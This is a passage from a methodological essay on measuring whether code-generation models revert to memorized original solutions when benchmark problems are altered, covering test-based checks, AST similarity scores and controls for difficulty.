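The example included only originals that the model had solved, since a model can hardly revert to a program it can't write. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much unsolved originals can add to the failure rate on variants. On BigCodeBench, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct solved 44.0% of the originals and failed 73.0% of the variants. Even if it failed the variant of every original it solved, at least 29 of those 73 points must have come from originals it also failed. One version of their index of harmful memorization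 therefore covers only tasks whose originals the model solved.

Choosing problems because the model solved them creates a drop by itself. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program once and a wrong one the next time. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 originals 90% of the time and the other 50 only 30% of the time. The variants are exactly as hard, and the model never reverts. A single attempt at each original solves about 60 of them, 45 from the first group and 15 from the second. On the variants of those 60, the model should pass about 45 (0.9 × 45 + 0.3 × 15), or 75%. That is 25 points below the 100% on the selected originals, though nothing about the variants caused the drop.

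The solution is to select the originals with one set of samples and score them with another. In this case, fresh samples would also score about 75% on the selected originals, and the drop would disappear.

The same correction applies to the main example. If fresh samples solve 144 of the 160 originals (90%), the drop is 27.5 points, not 37.5. The model then fails 10% of these originals through ordinary mistakes. If it makes such mistakes at the same rate on the variants, they account for 10 of the 15 points of failures that weren't reversions. Reversions are still 60% of the failures, but they now make up about four-fifths of the drop (22.5 of 27.5 points).

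Some researchers set the model to return its most likely program every time. This doesn't rule out lucky passes, because a program that passes by luck will be returned again on every run. The second attempt therefore has to use a reworded statement of the original problem.

The choice of baseline can matter even when the comparison isn't limited to problems a model originally solved. Xia and colleagues tested 51 models on their 100 subtle variants of HumanEval problems. The average score was 24.0% lower than on the same 100 originals, but only 5.0% lower than on the whole of HumanEval, because models generally did better on those 100 originals than on the full set. The 24.0% figure is the right one for studying reversion because it compares each variant with its own original.

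### Why a model might write the old program

Passing the original tests shows what a program does, but not why the model wrote it. The model may have recalled the old solution, missed the change, interpreted an ambiguous problem statement according to the original requirements, or switched to an easier task.

Models do recall solutions. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) damaged problem statements with typos, deleted words and cut-off endings, then gave them to five models. They used 20 old problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and 20 published in March 2025, after the models' release. At the three heaviest levels of damage, the models solved the old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and never solved the new ones. Four researchers who looked at examples thought that statements damaged above level 0.5, on a scale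 to 1, were impossible to solve. Yet all five models solved "Reverse Integer" from a statement that stopped in the middle of the word "integer" and gave no instruction for what to do with the number.

A model can write a program that solves the original problem without recalling that problem, by skipping the part of the statement that changed. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) includes a manual audit of 750 wrong results from programs that three models wrote for unaltered combinatorial problems. In 38% of them the main fault was a missing clause, more than twice the 16% in which the model had substituted a familiar kind of problem for the one it was given. If the missing clause is the edited one, the check will count the failure as a reversion. The results come from only twelve problems, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere.

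Models also sometimes solve a familiar problem instead of the one given when the problem has not been altered. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) lists "wrong problem mapping" among the main reasons models fail benchmark tasks. One example is HumanEval's problem 132, which is about nested brackets and resembles the much more common exercise of checking whether brackets balance. *MAS-Algorithm* (2026) lists recurrent failures that include treating "looks like X" as "is X" and forcing a task into an unrelated classic template.

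Researchers can measure how much reversion happens without recall by writing new originals, editing them in the same way, and showing the model only the variants. Because the originals are unpublished, the model can't remember programs that solve them. If 20% of its failures pass the originals' tests, then reversion that needs no memory of the particular problem accounts for a similar share of its failures on famous problems. The comparison is imperfect because a new original's task may still be more common than its variant's, just as finding the largest value is more common than finding the smallest.

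Running a failing program against the original tests still doesn't show whether the model noticed the edit, so checking that requires a separate test. For example, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) paired each altered task with a much simpler question that depended on the same changed condition.

Ambiguity is easier to check, because people can read the same statement. If several programmers who have never seen the original problem also solve it instead of the altered one, the altered statement is unclear. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* attributes many failures on the hard part of BigCodeBench to underspecified prompts combined with tests that require specific behaviour. If an altered problem has the same flaw, the original behaviour may be a reasonable guess.

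Retreat causes the most trouble for separating reversion from difficulty. A model that can't solve the variant may submit the nearest program it can write, and the check then counts a failure caused by difficulty as a reversion. This is unlikely with Edit A, since finding the smallest sum is as easy as finding the largest. It is somewhat more likely with Edit B, and much more likely with a variant that needs a whole new algorithm. Researchers should therefore report the reversion share separately for same-method and harder-method edits, because a high share on same-method edits is much stronger evidence that the model ignored the change.

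### Recitations that the check misses

The check can also miss failures caused by recitation. A model might write the length-counter program by reciting Kadane's algorithm from memory and then adjusting it clumsily. On lists such as [−1, 5, −3], the program's output matches that of neither reference solution, so the check puts it with the other failures.

Smaller adjustments can also hide a reversion. Suppose a program returns the sum of both elements when the list has two, and otherwise runs Kadane's algorithm unchanged. It gives the old answer on every discriminating input except two-element lists such as [5, −9], for which it correctly returns −4. If the old tests include even one such list, the program fails them.

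To catch this case, the researcher could record the proportion of discriminating inputs on which each program gives the old answer. A program that gives the old answer on nine inputs out of ten and the new answer on the tenth has mostly reverted. The researcher should decide in advance what proportion counts as a near-reversion and report near-reversions separately. This measure would still miss the length counter, because its outputs don't consistently match either reference solution. Detecting that kind of recitation requires comparing the code itself.

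The reversion share is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many failures come from memory, because missed recitations lower it and overlooked edits, ambiguity and retreat raise it.

### What code-generation studies have reported

No code-generation study from 2024 to 2026 seems to report a reversion share obtained by running failing programs on the original tests, even though this check takes little effort. The nearest published figure is still the 36% from a small numpy-100 pilot by Lai and colleagues in 2022. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) also describes models that received inverted problem statements and wrote programs for a different specification.

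Among the more recent studies, Zhang and colleagues have the most suitable design, because their MBPP+ variants have both old and new expected outputs for the same inputs. They measure reversion by how closely a program's code resembles the old reference solution, combined with the fall in score. These are the scores of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, the largest model in one of the families they tested:

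| Benchmark | Originals | Originals, reworded | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 75.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% |

The score falls by 17 points on BigCodeBench, and rewording alone might explain about three of them. Reversions could account for most of the other 14 or hardly any. The score doesn't drop on MBPP+, but the model could still have reverted on some variants and offset those failures by solving others whose originals it had failed. The change in score alone would not reveal those reversions.

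Zhang and colleagues examined ten randomly chosen tasks, five from each benchmark, that Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct had solved in the original form and failed in the altered form. GPT-5 then assessed whether each variant was clear and about as hard as its original. One of the ten was the reversed-binary variant, where running the failing program on the number 8 would nearly settle whether it had reverted to solving the original problem. Zhang and colleagues say that their index doesn't establish whether a task was in the training data, and that a more general failure to adapt remains possible.

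Xia and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored 7.6% lower on the subtle variants than on HumanEval, while base models, without that training, lost less than 1%. They took this as a sign of potential memorization or contamination. That may be right, but the instruction-following models also lost 3.4% when the original statements were only made wordier and 4.0% when they were made shorter. Sensitivity to wording could therefore explain about half of the 7.6%. HumanEval's tests are public, so running the failing programs on them would show how much of the rest comes from programs that solve the original problem instead of the variant.

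Sendyka and colleagues altered a well-known LeetCode exercise that asks for the median of two sorted arrays taken together. Their variant asks the program to "return the medians of the two arrays" and doesn't mention sorting. All five models still wrote programs for the single combined median, though this result concerns only one problem.

All five answers reverted to the original problem, but five answers to one problem are too few to estimate how often this happens in general. The problem statement is also unclear, since only the plural "medians" indicates that the program should return two numbers. The sentence about running time breaks off before giving a limit, and one of the constraints still concerns the combined length of the arrays. A careful programmer might well conclude that this was a damaged copy of the famous problem and solve the original instead. Sendyka and colleagues attribute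 the result to the problem's resemblance to a task in the training data, which is probably part of the explanation. Giving the same text to a few programmers who didn't know the original would have shown how much the wording contributed.

These results all come from models released before mid-2025. Yang and colleagues found almost no reversion in output prediction among the newest models they tested, so the older figures may not reflect how often current models revert when they write code.

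## Comparing failing programs with the old and new reference solutions

Running failing programs on the original tests misses copies of the old solution that the model broke while adjusting them, such as the length-counter answer to Edit B (the largest sum of a run of at least two elements). A person reading that program would immediately notice Kadane's recurrence. Researchers look for such resemblances in thousands of programs using AST similarity, the overlap between two programs' abstract syntax trees.

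### How tree comparison works

A parser turns each line of code into a tree. An assignment, for instance, has the variable on one branch and the expression on the other. Variable names are arbitrary, so many tools replace them all with a single symbol, here `v`. The recurrences in the old and new reference solutions for Edit B then look like this, with brackets showing what hangs below each node:

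```
old:  assign(v, max(v, plus(v, v)))
new:  assign(v, plus(v, max(v, v)))
```

Each tree has seven nodes. The tree edit distance between them is the smallest number of single-node changes (inserting, deleting or relabelling a node) that turns one into the other. The distance here is two, because `max` and `plus` have swapped places. Dividing the distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71.

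Suppose three models answer Edit B, and the main line of each program is one of these:

| Line in the model's program | Similarity to old | Similarity to new | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total = max(n, total + n)` | 1.00 | 0.71 | +0.29 |
| `total = n + max(last, total)` | 0.71 | 1.00 | −0.29 |
| `total = sum(nums[i:j])` | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |

The top line is Kadane's recurrence with different variable names, the middle one is the correct recurrence for Edit B, and the bottom one comes from a brute-force program that adds up every run. The correct line is 0.71 similar to the old solution because the old and new solutions are alike, so a high score in that column alone doesn't show copying. Subtracting the similarity to the new reference is useful because it removes the resemblance that any answer to the variant would have to the original.

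The absolute values also depend on the tool. Another common method counts how many complete subtrees of one program also occur in the other. Under this method, the similarity between the old and new recurrences is 0 instead of 0.71, because swapping `max` and `plus` changes every subtree larger than a single variable. A similarity of 0.5 in one study therefore can't be compared with 0.5 in another that used a different tool.

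### The memorization score

Zhang and colleagues expressed this difference as a single number in the first version of their paper, titled *Memorize or Generalize?* (March 2025). They used 283 of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, 226 for the main experiments and 57 for validation. GPT-4o altered each task in three ways. A mutation scrambles the text ("fnid teh area") and a paraphrase rewords it, but both preserve the meaning. Only the third, code rewriting, is a requirement edit, and it starts from the reference solution.

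The models were 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, set to return their most likely program. An open-source tool called Mayat measured the AST similarity. The memorization score is

((A − A_rew) + (A − A_mut) + (A − A_par)) / 3 + max(0, S_old − S_new),

where A is accuracy on the originals and the other three A's are accuracy on the rewritten, mutated and paraphrased tasks. S_old and S_new are the average similarities of the answers for the rewritten tasks to the old and new reference solutions. If the answers are closer to the new solutions, the second part of the formula is zero. Applied to the published accuracies and similarities, the formula gives the published scores to within about 0.006.

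Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on the 226 original problems and their solutions, and tested them during training. An epoch is one pass through the training tasks.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained on the originals | After 20 epochs | After 70 epochs | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained on the originals | After 20 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 61.5% | 82.3% | 95.1% | 40.7% | 39.3% | 62.4% |
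| Variants (code rewriting) | 44.2% | 42.9% | 44.7% | 42.0% | 19.0% | 26.5% |
| Mutated text | 47.3% | 73.9% | 85.8% | 32.7% | 32.3% | 50.9% |
| Paraphrased text | 62.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 42.5% | 37.6% | 60.2% |
| Held-out tasks | 56.1% | 47.4% | 50.9% | 35.1% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| Similarity to old | 0.157 | 0.499 | 0.624 | 0.133 | 0.364 | 0.639 |
| Similarity to new | 0.230 | 0.234 | 0.287 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.244 |
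| Memorization score | 0.100 | 0.428 | 0.538 | 0.016 | 0.286 | 0.560 |

"Untrained on the originals" means only that the model had not yet been trained on them in this experiment. Either model's earlier training data could have included MBPP problems.

### A score made entirely of accuracy drops

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest memorization score of the models tested. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it appeared to rely on memorized patterns instead of understanding the rewritten tasks. The similarities point the other way, as they noticed themselves. The model's answers were closer to the new solutions (0.230) than to the old ones (0.157), so the similarity part of the score is zero and the whole score comes from accuracy:

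(0.173 + 0.142 − 0.013) / 3 ≈ 0.10.

The model solved 139 of the 226 originals and 100 of the variants, a drop of 0.173. Harder variants could produce that drop without any copying. Accuracy dropped by 0.142 on the mutated text, where reversion can't be the cause of failure because the old program would still pass. Almost half of the lost accuracy in the score comes from these tasks, probably because the model had trouble reading scrambled words.

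The model may still have reverted to the old solutions in some cases. The similarities are averages over all its answers, and the 44% that passed the variants' tests are likely to look more like the new solutions. Suppose the passing programs had an average similarity of 0.10 to the old solutions and 0.35 to the new. The published averages would then imply similarities of 0.20 and 0.13 for the failing programs, so those programs would be closer to the old solutions. Computing the difference for failing programs alone would show whether this happened.

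One of the paper's examples shows the same difficulty. The original task asks for the area of a rectangle from its two sides, and the variant gives the perimeter and one side instead. The model's program computed (perimeter − 2 × side) × side, without halving the bracket. Zhang and colleagues describe this as memorization. For a perimeter of 10 and a side of 2, the correct area is 6 and the model's program returns 12, but the old program, which multiplies its two inputs, would return 20. The model's program correctly treats the new inputs as a perimeter and a side, but makes a mistake in the geometry.

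Two of the fine-tuned models multiplied the perimeter by the side. The original program multiplies its inputs in the same way, which makes this a much better example of reversion. The paper calls the calculation mathematically meaningless, which is true only of its geometry.

### A model trained on the originals

The fine-tuned models are useful because their exposure to the original problems is known. After 20 epochs, Qwen's answers to the variants were more than three times as similar to the old solutions as before, while their similarity to the new solutions had hardly changed. The difference between the two similarities (old minus new) rose from −0.073 to +0.265, as it should if the model is copying. This difference now accounts for about 0.265 of the 0.428 score.

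If every copied answer matched the old solution exactly and all other answers stayed as similar to it as before training, an average similarity of 0.499 would mean that about 41% of the answers were copies. This estimate is rough, and the true share could be lower, because training on the reference solutions also teaches a model their general style, or higher if the copies were inexact.

The accuracy gap between originals and variants grew from 17 to 39 points with training, almost entirely because the model scored better on the originals. It solved 100 variants before training and 97 after. After 70 epochs it solved 101, although its answers were by then even closer to the old solutions. A researcher who looked only at the widening gap might wrongly conclude that memorization had destroyed the model's ability to handle changed requirements.

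This could have happened in several ways. The model may have copied the old program mainly on variants it would have failed anyway, so that the type of failure changed more than the number. Training may also have made it worse on some variants and better on others. Or the tests for some variants may accept the old program, so a copied answer would pass.

Llama's results show why similarity is worth measuring. After 20 epochs, its accuracy on the original tasks had fallen slightly, which gave no sign that it had been trained on their solutions, but the similarity of its programs to those solutions had nearly tripled. Its accuracy on the variants fell from 42% to 19%. Copying may explain some of this drop, but at least part of it was a general loss of ability, because the model also went from solving 20 of the 57 held-out tasks to 8, and those tasks had no old solution to copy.

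The similarity of Qwen's answers to the old reference solutions rose to 0.50, while their similarity to the new ones stayed at 0.23. If the old and new solutions were nearly identical, copying from the old ones would have raised both figures, so GPT-4o probably changed the structure of many programs substantially. Those changes make copying easier to detect, but they also make it more likely that the variants differ from the originals in difficulty.

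### Lowering the score by getting worse

This memorization score can fall when a model gets worse at the original problems, even if it gets no better at following changed requirements. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce memorization in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, including problem translation, in which another model restated the task and described how it differed from the original. The memorization score dropped from 0.100 to 0.016, but accuracy on the variants went from 44.2% to 43.8%, a loss of one task. The gap between originals and variants narrowed because accuracy on the originals fell from 61.5% to 44.7%.

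They had a little more success with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They used the originals as the less preferred examples. Accuracy on the variants rose to 48.2%, but accuracy on the originals fell to 46.5%, and that fall accounted for most of the score's drop to 0.022. The paper acknowledges that both methods reduced the model's overall performance.

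Fine-tuning on the variants should have taught the model the new solutions, but accuracy on the variants stayed at about 44%, and the answers became more similar to the old solutions (0.397) than to the new (0.301). Training on an equal mixture of originals and variants gave similarities of 0.499 to the old solutions and 0.234 to the new, identical to three decimal places to the values after 20 epochs on the originals alone. That may be a coincidence, but a mistake in preparing the table is at least as likely, so this part of the experiment is weak evidence.

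### What the revised index changes

The revised paper replaces the score with an index, which has been called both the Memorization Risk Index and the Harmful Memorization Index. The index combines how closely the answers resemble the original solutions with how much performance drops on the rewritten tasks. It leaves out the scrambled text, which is an improvement because failures on it don't show whether a model reverted to the original solution.

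How an index combines the two parts determines whether the rest of the problem remains. If it adds them, a drop in accuracy can raise the score without any sign of copying, as it did for Qwen. Multiplying them prevents this, provided that the similarity part is similarity to the old solutions minus similarity to the new ones, with negative values set to zero. Qwen would then score 0 before fine-tuning and about 0.13 after 20 epochs (0.265 × 0.479, where 0.479 is the drop as a fraction of its accuracy on the originals). Multiplying by similarity to the old solutions alone would work less well, because Qwen would score 0.04 before fine-tuning even though its answers were closer to the new solutions.

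Multiplying the two averages still can't show that the copied programs are the ones that failed. A model might reuse old code successfully on variants where most of it still applies, and fail other variants because they are hard. Both averages would then be high, and so would their product, even with no reversion. Measuring the difference separately for each failing program before averaging avoids this problem.

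The revision also found that fine-tuning can substantially raise the index on held-out tasks. The model had not trained on the original versions of those tasks, so the increase can't come from memorizing their solutions during fine-tuning. Perhaps the training made the model more likely to write familiar kinds of programs.

### When the two references are nearly the same

Many good requirement edits change only a few nodes of the program. If the old and new solutions each have 40 nodes and differ in two, a perfect copy of the old one scores 1.00 against the old and 0.95 against the new. Chance differences in coding style could easily hide this 0.05 difference. Averaging it with differences from larger edits is also misleading, because the same behaviour produces a larger difference when the edit is larger.

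Dividing by the distance between the references puts all edits on one scale. Let d_old and d_new be the tree edit distances from the model's program to the old and new solutions, and let D be the distance between the two solutions. The scaled difference is

(d_new − d_old) / D.

The score is +1 for an exact copy of the old solution and −1 for an exact match with the new one. It always stays between these values because the direct distance between two trees is never longer than a route through a third. In the example with Edit B, the three lines score +1, −1 and 0.

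Scaling doesn't remove the noise, however. When D is only 2, an unrelated choice such as writing a loop differently can move a program halfway along the scale if it happens to bring it closer to one reference. For small edits it is better to compare only the lines that should differ:

1. Compare the old and new reference solutions and mark the parts that changed. For Edit B these are the recurrence and the starting values.
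2. Find the part of the model's program that does the same job. For Edit B this is the line that updates the running sum.
3. Label that part as old, new or neither, before looking at how the program did on the tests.

The length-counter program would get the label "old", since its recurrence is Kadane's. A brute-force program has no recurrence to compare and would get "neither". Two people should label a sample independently, because deciding which lines do the same job takes some judgement.

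For Edit A (the smallest sum), the two solutions differ only in their two calls to `max`, which become `min`. Some tools discard function names along with variable names and would treat the solutions as identical. A quick test on the reference solutions catches this, since the distance between them would be zero. Edits like this one hardly need a code comparison anyway, because running the program on the original tests gives a clear answer.

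### One natural solution, or many

A very short task may have only one sensible program. Anyone asked for the area of a rectangle from its two sides will multiply them, so a match with the published solution is no evidence of copying. If the altered task gives the perimeter and one side, a model that still multiplies the two numbers may have overlooked the word "perimeter", so this error is not proof of copying either. A match is better evidence that a particular program was the source when the solution is longer and has arbitrary details, such as an unusual order of checks or an unneeded variable.

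Longer tasks have the opposite problem, because a correct program may look nothing like the reference. This is common even in MBPP+, where programs are short. Before fine-tuning, Qwen solved 44.2% of the variants, but the average similarity of all its answers to the new solutions was only 0.230. Even if its failing programs had zero similarity to those solutions, its passing programs could have averaged no more than 0.52. Low similarity to the references therefore doesn't prove that a program is wrong or that it has abandoned the old solution's logic.

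It helps to collect several correct solutions for each version of the task and measure the failing program's distance to the nearest old solution and the nearest new one. The model's own passing answer to the original task is especially useful as an old solution, because it has the model's style and may be the program the model would repeat. The collection should also include the same model's passing answers to the variant from other attempts. Otherwise, the shared style will make its failing programs look closer to the old solutions than they are.

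### Copied logic in different code

A model can also reproduce the behaviour of a program from its training data in code that looks different. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They gave each model the signature of a function from its training data and up to 250 tokens (short pieces of text) of preceding context, but not the function's description. The model had to write the rest of the function.

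Their definition of functional memorization has three conditions:

- The model's function gives the same results as the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
- Its text has little overlap with the original, meaning a BLEU score below 0.75.
- A reference model, as similar as possible but without the same exposure to the code, does not reach 80% when given the same opening.

The last condition is there because a capable model might work out the function from its name and surroundings. Training a second large model on everything except one function would be far too expensive, so Meeus and colleagues used earlier checkpoints, copies of the same model saved before it trained on that code. The comparison is approximate because some of the code was also in the earlier training data.

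They tested four open models (OLMo-3 in two sizes, StarCoder and CrystalCoder) on functions of 10 to 50 lines in up to five programming languages. A language model first selected functions with meaningful logic, such as fixed business rules, leaving up to 5,000 in each dataset. The functions were hard to run because they came from real projects and depended on other files and outside services. A coding agent built a working environment for each function and wrote ten inputs. It then compared the return values, errors, printed output and any changes to files or objects. This gave a usable result for about 90% of the functions and took two to five minutes per function on average, depending on the language.

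Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. More than 90% of the functions flagged by the execution test had too little textual overlap to reach the BLEU threshold. In one example, the larger OLMo-3 model reproduced hard-coded logic in completely restructured code. The code had a BLEU score of 0.26, but its outputs matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier checkpoint's outputs matched on none.

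On altered problems too, a low similarity to the old solution doesn't rule out copied logic, but these percentages don't estimate how often models revert. The models were completing the original function, with no changed requirement to follow, and the selection favoured functions that an owner would want to protect.

Besides BLEU, which compares text, Meeus and colleagues tried the two methods of tree comparison described above and several other measures of code similarity. The best substitute for running the code was asking a language model whether the two functions were equivalent. The model recognized 68% of the matches and wrongly accepted 1% of the functions that didn't match. Tree comparison was less reliable.

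A judge like this could help where an original problem has no usable tests, but it would miss many reversions. If 60% of failures were reversions, a judge with those error rates would label about 41% of failures as reversions. The correction for known error rates that was used with the original tests recovers the 60%, as long as the judge performs as well on failed variants as it did on these functions. Where tests exist, running them is cheaper and more accurate.

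### Combining the two checks

Running the program on the original tests catches copied logic in unfamiliar code, and comparing the code catches copies that no longer work. A researcher who does both can sort each failing program into one of four groups:

| | The changed part matches the old solution | The changed part doesn't match the old solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the old tests** | Reversion, in familiar code | Reversion, in different code |
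| **Fails the old tests** | Possible copy, adjusted or broken | No sign of reversion |

Only programs in the top row count towards the reversion share. The bottom-left group, which includes the length-counter program, needs a separate count because even a programmer who had learned Kadane's algorithm properly might write such a program after underestimating the new requirement.

A reference model, such as an earlier checkpoint that never trained on the original problem, can help explain this group. If it writes the same kind of broken adaptation just as often, memory of that particular solution is an unlikely explanation. Most commercial models have no such checkpoint available, but researchers can instead count broken adaptations on variants of unpublished problems that are solved by the same method. A much higher rate on variants of the famous problems would suggest that the published solutions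 are responsible, provided the two sets of variants are about equally hard.

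## Controlling for the difficulty of the altered problem

A model that can't solve a variant may fall back on the old program, so even a high reversion share doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause. What the researcher needs is an estimate of how far the score would have fallen if the model had never seen the original. Six controls can help with this, and they hold different things fixed:

| Control | What it holds fixed | Main weakness |
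|---|---|---|
| Human solve rates and times on both versions | Difficulty for people | Models find different things hard |
| Structural measures of the reference solutions | Length, branches, lines executed | A short solution can be hard to find |
| Same-method and harder-method edits of one original | The original and how well known it is | Even a same-method edit can add difficulty |
| Meaning-preserving edits | The correct program | They measure sensitivity to change, not added difficulty |
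| Swapping which version is familiar | The pair of problems | It requires control over what the model trains on |
| A model not exposed to the original | The variant | Such a model is rarely available and may be weaker |

### Comparing drops on familiar and unfamiliar problems

The comparison of drops is the drop in performance on familiar problems minus the drop on unfamiliar problems given the same kind of edit. Familiar problems are ones whose solutions the model has probably seen, and unfamiliar ones are unpublished or newer than its training data. The model has no old solution to recall for unfamiliar problems, so the drop on them estimates how much the edit alone lowers performance.

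In this invented example, the log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

| | Originals | Variants | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems | 90% | 60% | 30 | 1.79 |
| Unfamiliar problems | 70% | 58% | 12 | 0.52 |
| Excess on familiar problems | | | 18 | 1.27 |

Comparing drops in percentage points is misleading near the ceiling because an edit lowers the score only slightly when nearly every problem is easy for the model. Lowering a score of 90% by 0.52 in log-odds gives 84%, so the edit alone should have lowered the score on the familiar problems by about 6 points, not 12. This leaves 24 points of their drop unexplained.

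Measuring the drop in percentage points and in log-odds can give opposite results. Suppose familiar problems fall from a 95% pass rate to 85% and unfamiliar ones from 60% to 45%. The unfamiliar problems lose more percentage points (15 against 10), but the familiar ones lose about twice as much in log-odds (1.21 against 0.61). Log-odds are usually the better choice, though using them assumes that an edit multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor everywhere. If the two scales give opposite results, the finding is too fragile to support a conclusion.

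A large excess doesn't prove reversion, because memory can also raise the score on the originals. In the example, a model with no memory of the familiar originals might have solved 72% of them. The drop from 72% to 60% on the variants would then reflect only the difficulty added by the edit, and the whole excess would come from recalled answers to the originals. The gap widened in much the same way when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The researcher therefore still has to run the failing programs on the original tests.

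The excess is also imprecise, since it combines the errors of four scores. With 100 problems in each group and one program per problem, the 95% interval around 18 points runs from about 1 to 35, treating the four scores as independent. A logistic regression can use the same data more fully:

```
log-odds of passing = a + b·familiar + c·edited + d·(familiar × edited)
```

Here `familiar` and `edited` are 1 or 0. In the example, c, the effect of the edit, is −0.52, and d, the excess, is −1.27. The researcher can add terms for the type of edit and the length of the solution, and should account for originals that are used more than once.

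The unfamiliar problems should resemble the familiar ones in topic and style, and writing new ones gives the most control. Yang and colleagues sampled list-processing programs from a small language for this purpose. Using problems published after the model's training ended takes less work. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) treated the training cutoff as a natural experiment in this way on code benchmarks. But the comparison should stay within one model. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that newer models are both more capable and more exposed to published benchmarks, so comparing old and new models mixes the two effects.

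### How people do on both versions

No study of code models seems to have published human solve rates for both its original problems and their variants. The programmers who reviewed Zhang and colleagues' variants only judged their difficulty. The best human data come from programming courses, where teachers alter exam questions to discourage copying.

*Superficial Code-guise* (Fowler and Zilles, 2021) studied an introductory Python course with up to 600 students. Fowler and Zilles altered 44 questions in up to three ways at a time. Some alterations only renamed things, but others changed the requirements, such as by asking for the sum of the first five elements of a list instead of the last three. Students had practised 29 of the originals as homework. The other 15 appeared only on exams, so they were as new to the students as the variants were.

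This let Fowler and Zilles make the comparison of drops with human students. When the original was new, students did about as well on the variants as on the originals, and no single type of alteration changed the predicted chance of a correct answer by more than 11 percentage points. When students had practised the original, they did clearly worse on variants with changed constants, reversed conditions or different data types, with scores close to those on entirely new questions.

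Familiarity would produce this pattern, but the exams were online and unsupervised, so some students may have copied old answers. The paper also reports larger effects, up to 23 points, for variants of homework questions. That analysis excluded the original homework questions, so these figures don't measure the drop from a practised version.

*Quickly Producing "Isomorphic" Exercises* (2024), a follow-up over several semesters, found that students scored 5 to 11 points higher on versions available in their study materials than on new alterations. More substantial alterations tended to be harder, but the effect of each type varied by semester, so a difficulty estimate from one class may not apply to another.

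Solve rates can also hide differences in effort. Butler, Challen and Xie (2020), in *Data-Driven Investigation into Variants of Code Writing Questions*, analysed three midterm exams, each taken by more than 700 students. In one question, students had to count the even, odd, positive or negative values in a linked list, depending on the variant, and the model solutions differed in a single condition. Across the exams, some variants had unequal scores, while others had equal scores but differed significantly in the effort they took. Researchers who collect human data should therefore record solving times too.

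To get comparable figures, the researcher should assign each person at random to the original or the variant, since anyone who solves both gets practice from the first. The participants also shouldn't know the original, or they will have the same advantage as the model. The study needs about 290 attempts at each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the solve rate from 80% to 70%. That is too many for most single variants, but the researcher can pool variants with the same kind of edit.

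Even good human data may not predict which problems are hard for a model. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o mini a short function that checks whether a string consists entirely of digits. The model correctly predicted that the function would return True for the string "1", but it predicted False after they rewrote the starting value 0 as `3 + -3` and the step of 1 as `66 + -65`. Few people who could follow the first version would fail on the second. Conversely, a technique that most programmers have never used may be easy for a model that has seen thousands of examples of it. Equal human solve rates are good evidence that an edit added little difficulty in general, but the edited problem may still be harder for the model.

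### Structural measures and the model's own score

Structural measures take little extra work because the reference solutions already exist. The researcher can count the lines and branches in the original and altered solutions, then run both on the same inputs and count the lines executed. Yang and colleagues, for example, chose altered programs that executed nearly the same lines as the originals. Comparing executed lines catches edits that make a program trivial, such as by making it return immediately.

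These counts are a better guide to how hard it is to predict a program's output than to how hard it is to write the program, because a short program can be hard to find. The reference solutions for the maximum subarray problem and Edit B (the largest sum of a run of at least two elements) both read the list once and use one `max` and one addition to update the running sum. Apart from the starting values, they are almost the same size, but Edit B requires a new recurrence, and matching on structure would miss that difficulty.

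Matching problems on the tested model's own score is circular. If a model solves a hard familiar problem 90% of the time because it remembers the answer, matching on score will pair that problem with an easy unfamiliar one. After the edit, the remembered answer no longer helps with the hard problem, while the unfamiliar problem is still easy, so some of the excess failures come from the matching.

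Matching variants to their originals by difficulty can hide ignored requirement changes if the researcher measures difficulty by the tested model's own results. If the researcher calls a variant harder whenever the model fails it, every answer that solves the original problem instead counts as evidence of difficulty. Keeping only variants that the model solves as often as their originals removes the drop in performance altogether. Another model's scores help only if that model hasn't learned the same published solutions.

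### Several edits of one original

Comparing variants of the same original problem controls for how well known the original is. One variant can be solved with the original method, while another needs a harder method. If a model solves only the first, difficulty is a likely explanation. Difficulty is less likely to be the cause when the model fails both by returning the original answers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides such pairs for competition mathematics.

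The two edits should change a similar amount of text in similar places, or one may be easier to notice. Even an edit that keeps the solution method the same can affect difficulty. In their full data, Fowler and Zilles found that reversing a condition, such as changing "positive" to "negative", significantly lowered students' chances of a correct answer.

An edit that makes the problem easier is also worth including. For the maximum subarray problem, a variant could ask for the largest sum of exactly two neighbouring elements, which takes one simple loop and no running total. On [1, 2, 3] the answer is 5, while Kadane's algorithm returns 6. If a model still writes Kadane's algorithm, added difficulty is not a plausible explanation, though the model may have missed the words "exactly two". Such edits are hard to find for problems that are already very simple.

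### Meaning-preserving edits as a control

Guan and colleagues measured background sensitivity, the effect of changes that leave the correct answer alone, in ten models with five kinds of edits to code. The models had to predict a function's output (on the CRUXEval benchmark) or translate a program from Python to Java (on CodeNet and two other benchmarks). The table counts the models whose score fell by more than ten points:

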